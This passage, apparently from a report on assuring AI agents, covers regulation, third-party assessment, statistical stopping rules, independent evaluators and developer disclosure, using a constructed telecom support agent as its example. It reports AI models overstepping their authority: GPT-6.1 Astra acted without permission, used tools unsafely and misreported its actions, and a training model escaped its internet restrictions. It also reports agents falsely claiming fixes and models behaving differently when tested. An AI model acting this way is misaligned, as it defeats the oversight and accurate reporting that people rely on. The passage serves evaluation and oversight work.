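The other reply is to make doubts a required part of the case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) asks authors to search for such doubts, which it calls defeaters, and answer them, so that a favourable conclusion has survived some attempts to refute it. This seems the better protection for a small company, because it needs no outside firm. But people can record only the doubts that occur to them, and thezvi raises the same worry about OpenAI's plan to list the remaining risks of each training run. Recording a doubt also protects nobody if the release goes ahead while the doubt is unresolved, as the Nimrod case shows.

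### What laws and frameworks require

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the only binding text among the five compared here. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and some public services, as well as AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy, so it covers AI agents even though the Act does not name them.

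The telecom agent would probably not count as high-risk, because selling top-ups and restoring phone lines are not on the list. If the company served customers in the EU, the Act's main requirement for the agent itself would be that customers know they are dealing with an AI system. Consumer and data protection law would still apply. The developer of the rented model may have separate duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Meeting those duties would not show that one company's support agent follows its policy, because the duties concern only the model.

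NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, groups risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and does not address agents specifically. NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that covers agents' security and identity, but the initiative has not yet turned the framework into requirements for agents.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It is voluntary unless a contract requires it, and it has no requirements specific to agents. An outside body can certify that a company's management system meets the standard, but this certification does not establish that any particular agent works.

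Two government frameworks explicitly address AI agents. The UK's cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, tells public bodies that build or buy AI to test whether an agent exploits loopholes in its goals and whether people can override it. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post from CDDO, the UK government's digital office, describes the framework as a shared baseline that departments can adapt. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is also voluntary. It advises companies to limit an agent's access and autonomy before release, and to keep named people accountable for what it does.

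| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | UK framework | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes | No | Only by contract | No | No |
| Names agents? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks and rules | Risk management, with tests against thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | Measure performance in conditions like those of use | Document how the system is verified | Compare results with each requirement | Test task completion, policy compliance and tool use |
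| Data | Relevant, representative and, as far as possible, error-free (Article 10) | Document how data was chosen | Manage quality and record provenance | Measure gaps, errors and coverage | Limit access to sensitive data |
| Robustness | Appropriate accuracy, and resistance to faults and attacks (Article 15) | Evaluate security and resilience | Left to the company's risk assessment | Stress tests, planted faults, simulated attacks | Test responses to errors and unusual cases |
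| Fairness | Look for bias in data and reduce it (Article 10) | Evaluate and document bias | Assess effects on people and groups | Audit for bias and check against equality law | Treat unfair actions as a risk |
| Explanations | Transparency that lets deployers interpret outputs (Article 13) | Explain and document the model | Give users the information they need | Use attribution tools and check that users understand | Tell users what the agent can do |
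| Runtime checks | Logs, human oversight, monitoring after release (Articles 12, 14 and 72) | Monitor in use and be able to switch off | Monitor and keep event logs | Watch for drift and test handover to people | Human approval, gradual release, monitoring |

These frameworks are much more alike than you would expect from their legal status, and a company that kept good records for one could reuse most of them for another. The differences matter more in the details. For instance, the UK framework suggests attribution tools such as SHAP, which is based on Shapley values and so is poorly suited to an agent's long runs.

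The Act has the clearest rule on persistence. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new assessment against the requirements, unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment. Mirto and colleagues point to a similar idea in US guidance on medical devices, which lets a manufacturer describe changes to its AI in advance.

None of the five can establish whether all the risks have been identified. The UK framework includes the principle "Look for What Wasn't Intended", and the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider risks that appear in monitoring data after release. Either might have helped the phone company discover needless sales sooner, but only if somebody had read the relevant conversations.

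### An assessment framework and its first test

A company can follow all of these frameworks and still be the only one assessing its own work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for an outside assessor.

The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and members of affected communities. The assessor then interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring in use, and collects the data, code and documents. The assessor grades both the team's process and its results against a grid of best practices with four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For organisational feasibility, for example, the process grade depends on whether the team studied how staff already do the task, and the results grade depends on whether the AI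 system fits the way the organisation works.

Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. This is a good feature because it prevents a company from passing when evidence is missing. None of the ratings forbids deployment. Kim and colleagues intend the process to produce recommendations, which the assessor follows up later.

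Two of the researchers tried the procedure on two real systems. They interviewed four employees at a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, and seven people at a public agency about a tool that helped allocate housing assistance. They learned that the firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. One designer called the result "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way of finding out.

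The team also interviewed six experts and gave each a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Most found it comprehensive and expected it to be usable. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, and another found the framework less applicable to general-purpose AI. Three suggested changes for companies that, like the phone company, use another developer's model.

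This is thin evidence that the procedure works. The researchers did not collect data, performance results or documents for either system, so the half of the framework used to grade outcomes remains untested. They designed the grid using what they learned from the document tool, so the housing system was the only fresh trial. The firm had already abandoned the document tool, and finding faults in a known failure is easier than predicting one. Nobody from an affected community took part, and the experts came through professional contacts and referrals. The researchers also did not compare the procedure with an ordinary internal review.

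Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call their evidence exploratory. They cite an earlier finding that about two thirds of tools for responsible AI offer no evidence of usefulness, so even a small trial gives their tool more evidence than most have. But neither system was described as an agent that acts through tools, and a good rating would be weak support for deploying such an agent.

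### A process or a threshold

Most of the requirements in the table above are process requirements, which a company satisfies by doing the work and documenting it. Unlike thresholds, they don't require the result to be good enough, so a company could meet them even if the work showed that its agent is dangerous.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems both to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance and to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it lets providers choose the numbers. NIST's framework recommends stopping development and deployment when risks are unacceptable, but it doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. The UK framework calls for teams to write down targets at the start, such as a maximum error rate. It also rules out deploying any system "without adequate testing", though each department has to decide what is adequate.

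This restraint is reasonable because a wrong top-up costs a customer a few pounds while a wrong dose of medicine may kill someone, so no single error rate could suit both. But a company under pressure to release its agent can choose a threshold that the agent already meets.

Even a fixed limit on the breach rate is incomplete without a burden of proof. Suppose a company will tolerate a rate of 0.5%, and its agent breaks a rule in 2 of 300 independent runs, or 0.67%. With 95% confidence, the company can say that the true rate is below about 2.1%, or that it is above about 0.1%, so the runs don't establish whether the agent meets the limit.

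| Rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| Deploy unless the tests show that the rate is above 0.5% | Deploy, because it could be as low as 0.1% |
| Deploy only if the tests show that the rate is below 0.5% | Don't deploy, because it could be as high as 2.1% |

The two rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same results. The first rule also gives companies a reason to test less, since a small test can rarely prove that anything is wrong. The second rule is clearly better for serious harms, although it may require thousands of runs.

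Developers of frontier models also use thresholds based on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as cybersecurity, needs safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. People still have to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

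### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model continued without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken.

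The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports progress on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult, and describes a choice between persistence and restraint. The new model might well have scored better on a test that measured only completed tasks.

OpenAI's decision shows that test results can stop a launch even when no law requires it. The standard the model had to meet is less clear. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not identify the two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far it fell short, or whether OpenAI set the standard before seeing the results.

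If the bar was the previous model's score, it is only as good as that model, and the UK AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The bar can also drop with each release. If a company accepts each new version that is no more than 10% worse than the last, the eighth version can be nearly twice as bad as the first (1.1⁷ = 1.95).

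The case is also weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under greater pressure, because a company can more easily withhold a product that customers would dislike than one they want. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as normal business because the model would not have been good for users.

A stopping rule has to cover use as well as testing, because tests before release can miss failures that appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after the model failed in ways the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

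### Safety cases before training continues

On the day of the Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In these runs a model tries tasks, often with real tools, and learns from its scores, so it can cause harm long before anyone deploys it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

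The proposal is mostly a process, but it includes one firm stopping rule: the run should pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI had already introduced a manual version. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), teams were expected to pause the affected activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation was false.

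An incident on 20 September shows how such a rule can fail. A different OpenAI model that was meant to have no internet access during training got through a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, but Mint reports that the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff missed it by about two hours. An automatic pause would have helped if nobody had acknowledged the alert, but not if someone had acknowledged it at once and then spent two hours investigating, so the time limit needs to cover the decision too.

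thezvi thinks that the full list of guidelines would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This seems right. A blocked attempt is evidence about the model, and a company that counts only successful ones will learn less as its safeguards improve.

By November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Its leaders then proposed that all developers prove their safeguards are adequate before their models pass agreed capability limits. For the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

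OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would give regulators a number, but the company's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also doesn't measure whether a model stays within its limits. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

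### Constructed example: stopping rules for the telecom agent

The phone company decides to try the new top-up rule on 5% of customers for six days. For everyone else, staff approve top-ups again, this time with the customer's remaining data on their screen. Before the trial starts, the company writes down three rules:

1. If the agent restores a line whose recorded contract has ended, it loses the restoration tool at once.
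2. If the trial shows, with 95% confidence, that it fails to mention remaining data in more than 1% of top-up requests from customers with over 1 GB left, it loses the top-up tool.
3. A manager who has no sales target reads 100 unflagged conversations a week and can suspend the agent for any serious harm, whether or not it is on the list.

During the trial, 210 customers with more than 1 GB left ask for a top-up. The agent tells 204 of them how much data they have and asks whether they still want more, and 120 of those 204 decline. It sells to the other 6 (2.9% of the 210) without mentioning their remaining data. With 95% confidence, the true rate is above 1.2%.

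The sales team points out that the agent followed the new rule 97% of the time and asks for another week. The company had set the limit before anyone knew the result, so it removes the top-up tool that afternoon.

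## Independent assessment and public disclosure

The phone company set its own limits, ran its own trial and judged the result. It says it acted on a bad result, but customers have to trust its account. Outsiders can get better evidence if an independent party assesses the agent, or if the company publishes enough for them to check its reasoning.

### Why it matters who runs the test

A company that assesses its own agent decides which cases to test, how to run them and what to publish. Each decision can weaken the evidence even if everyone is honest. The phone company's staff wrote test tasks that couldn't reveal needless sales, though they weren't trying to hide them. Staff also tend to look for a fault in the test when their agent fails, and often find one, but they have much less reason to look when it passes.

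Suppose half of the agents on the market are fit for use, and a test passes 90% of the fit ones and 30% of the unfit ones. If an outsider runs the test once on every agent and publishes all the results, 75% of the agents that pass are fit (0.45/0.60). Now suppose each developer runs the same test up to three times and publishes only a pass. Nearly all the fit agents pass at least once, but so do 66% of the unfit ones (1 − 0.7³, if the attempts are independent), so only about 60% of the agents with a published pass are fit.

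A developer's bad results are easier to trust than its good ones, because a developer rarely gains by inventing a failure. When OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in the company's own tests, outsiders had little reason to doubt it. However, a frightening result can also serve as advertising for a model's abilities.

Independent assessors can still get misleading results from a bad test. An outsider who ran SWE-bench Verified, for example, would have used the same faulty hidden tests as everyone else. Outsiders also know the system less well than its developers, so they depend heavily on what the developers show them.

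### What an assessor can learn with more access

| Access | What an assessor can conclude | What the assessor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own report | Whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it describes | Errors and omissions in that evidence |
| The agent's outputs | How often it fails on cases the assessor chooses | Forbidden steps on the way to a good result, and failures on inputs nobody tries |
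| Logs, including written reasoning | Whether it broke rules, both in tests and in real use | Unwritten reasons, and facts that the log records wrongly |
| The model's internals | Whether a particular representation changed a decision | Misconduct that the available tools can't read |
| Training records | What the developer rewarded, and whether test tasks were in the data | Traits that pass through data that looks harmless |

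An assessor who sees only outputs can prove that an agent fails, but would probably miss a backdoor in a poisoned model. An assessor with access to logs would see the forbidden restorations in Huang's telecom runs. An assessor with access to the model's internals can check, as Gurnee and colleagues did, whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

But more access isn't always more useful. Tools for inspecting a model's internals were little help with the harder models in *AuditBench*, while Treutlein and colleagues' human auditor caught every saboteur from reports and transcripts. An assessor who has to negotiate access to a company's agent should probably ask for a random sample of real logs before the model's internals.

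The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to lead a root cause investigation whenever an autonomous agent causes a serious incident. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. They would also read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transcripts show what the agents did, new runs with one condition changed can test a suspected cause, and training records can show whether the developer unintentionally rewarded the behaviour.

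Developers have started to give some assessors this kind of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The pilot assessed the risk that agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) goes further and describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. An evaluator of this kind might have heard the two OpenAI employees' warning about poor monitoring, which no test of a model's outputs would have revealed.

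### What developers of agents disclose

Most companies that buy an agent have to rely on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the public could learn about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

A search using language models found 95 candidate agents. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things in its environment. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. It had to attract wide public interest or come from a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. The 30 that qualified were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. A support agent that a phone company builds for itself would not qualify.

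Seven researchers used websites, documentation and published papers to fill in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They did not test the agents. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, and only four gave substantive comments.

| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
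| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The three agents with documented outside tests were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four agents fall into neither of the two groups for outside testing, perhaps because their developers published too little to classify them. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

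Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. The difference matters because a developer may test an agent without publishing anything. Suppose 60 of 100 developers test their agents, and 40 get good results and 20 get bad ones. Half of those with good results publish them, and nobody publishes bad ones. Of the 80 developers who publish nothing, 40 have tested and 40 have not. A buyer can't tell which are which, but has some reason for concern, because half of the 40 who tested got bad results, compared with a third of all developers who tested.

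Documented compliance standards were much more common than disclosed safety results. Twenty-five of the agents had a documented standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. These standards mainly concern how a company protects information. Twenty-five agents disclosed no internal safety results, so at least 20 of those had a documented compliance standard.

Disclosure was worst for the platforms that a business like the phone company might use. Information was missing for 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat products. Platform providers often leave guardrails to their customers, who usually can't inspect the underlying model. The provider and the customer can therefore each assume that the other has done the testing.

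The Index is a limited measure of safety because it records whether information exists. A thoroughly documented unsafe agent would score better than a safe one with no documentation. Its counts also involve some judgement. The main findings list four agents with their own system cards, while a case study in the same paper mentions two. Such differences wouldn't change the general picture, but some of these products will have changed since 2025.

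### Who pays the assessor

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

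On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide reports that it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since their partnership was announced in December 2025. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic as a client, but the partnership gives it a reason not to upset the company.

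The letter's condition on payment seems too weak. It allows a fixed fee, but an assessor who hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to please the client. A common fund that chose the assessor and paid the same whatever the result would remove more of this pressure, as would a rule requiring companies to publish their reason for replacing an assessor.

METR is closer to this arrangement. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses significant free access to the companies' models. The Straits Times reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. This objection is hard to resolve completely, since the few people able to assess frontier models are likely to know the people who build them. It is a good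 reason to publish such ties and to use several assessors whose ties differ.

### Findings the public cannot check

An independent assessor may see evidence that they cannot share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

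How much readers learn from an outside review depends on the reviewers' access and the company's control over publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal report, without employee-like access. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions. But even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because readers of a favourable review can't normally know whether an unfavourable one was withheld.

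METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact it, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is evidence that an assessor with deep access can still disagree publicly with the company it assesses.

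The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which the company makes two years' progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) After 11 weeks with internal data, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, which extends well to either side of the threshold.

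METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. It helps readers to know that something important is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" or "verifying" the risk that models escape human control. Auditors normally compare a clear claim with an agreed standard. Developers don't make standardised claims about this risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. A model may do well on a test of its intentions because it learned in training to do well on such tests. Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine.

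This seems right for frontier models, where the methods themselves are in dispute and outside criticism could improve them. Some details need to stay secret, such as a working attack on a system that is still in use. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a phone company's support agent. The company could publish the number of tests, the breaches of each rule, the dates and the versions without helping attackers, while withholding the text of successful prompt injections.

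### Voluntary promises and a new profession

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". This wording allows for limited scrutiny, since an evaluator might do no more than report measurements. Tom's Guide notes that the companies also keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. A company that dislikes its assessor's questions can therefore limit what the assessor finds or publishes without breaking its pledge.

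METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. But Anthropic says there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The UK is trying to improve the supply of competent assessors. In its 2025 roadmap, the government estimated that 524 companies worked in the UK's AI assurance market and employed about 12,500 people. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of that market. They reported trouble finding staff who knew machine learning, law, governance and standards. They also struggled to get enough information from the companies they assessed, which worried about commercial secrets or didn't know what an assessor needed.

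The government planned to convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need and set out what information they require for different kinds of work. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. That is well under 1% of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend, so the developers' money may shape the profession more than the government's.

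The roadmap gives nobody the power to make a company accept an assessment. Better assessors could still give companies a reason to accept one if customers or insurers began to ask for their reports. At the time, buyers had little basis for judging assessors, because none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

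The UK government considered certifying assessors' procedures and accrediting their firms, but decided that the market was not ready. Certifying a procedure might lead people to think that experts agree on it when they don't, and could make it harder for assessors to improve their methods. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the cost.

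A company that edits its agent's prompt every week would create at least 26 new deployments while waiting six months for a certificate, and the certificate would describe a version that customers no longer use. An assessor can reduce this problem by naming the exact deployment, listing the changes that would invalidate the certificate, and checking recent logs without notice. Repeated checks cost more than a single audit, but they provide evidence about the agent customers are using.

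Outside assessment is therefore worth having if its terms are public, even when the assessor is imperfect. Because assessors are scarce, it makes most sense for agents that can do serious harm. For other agents, a company that publishes its full results, including the bad ones, may give customers more useful evidence than a certificate issued without supporting evidence.

### Constructed example: an outsider assesses the telecom agent

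The phone company hires an outside assessor to examine the agent, which no longer has its top-up tool. The fee is fixed and paid in advance. The assessor chooses the tests and can publish everything except customers' details and the text of successful attacks.

The company gives the assessor its logs, but it can't provide the model's internals or training records because it rents the model. The assessor picks recent conversations at random and phones the customers until 300 have answered. Twelve of them (4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%) still have a fault that the agent told them it had fixed. In the first trial, staff who read the logs estimated 36 cases in 3,000 conversations, or 1.2%. A reader can't tell from many of the logs that the fault persisted.

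The company publishes the assessor's report with the date and the version tested. When the developer updates the model two weeks later, the company removes the words "independently assessed" from its website and asks the assessor to repeat the calls.
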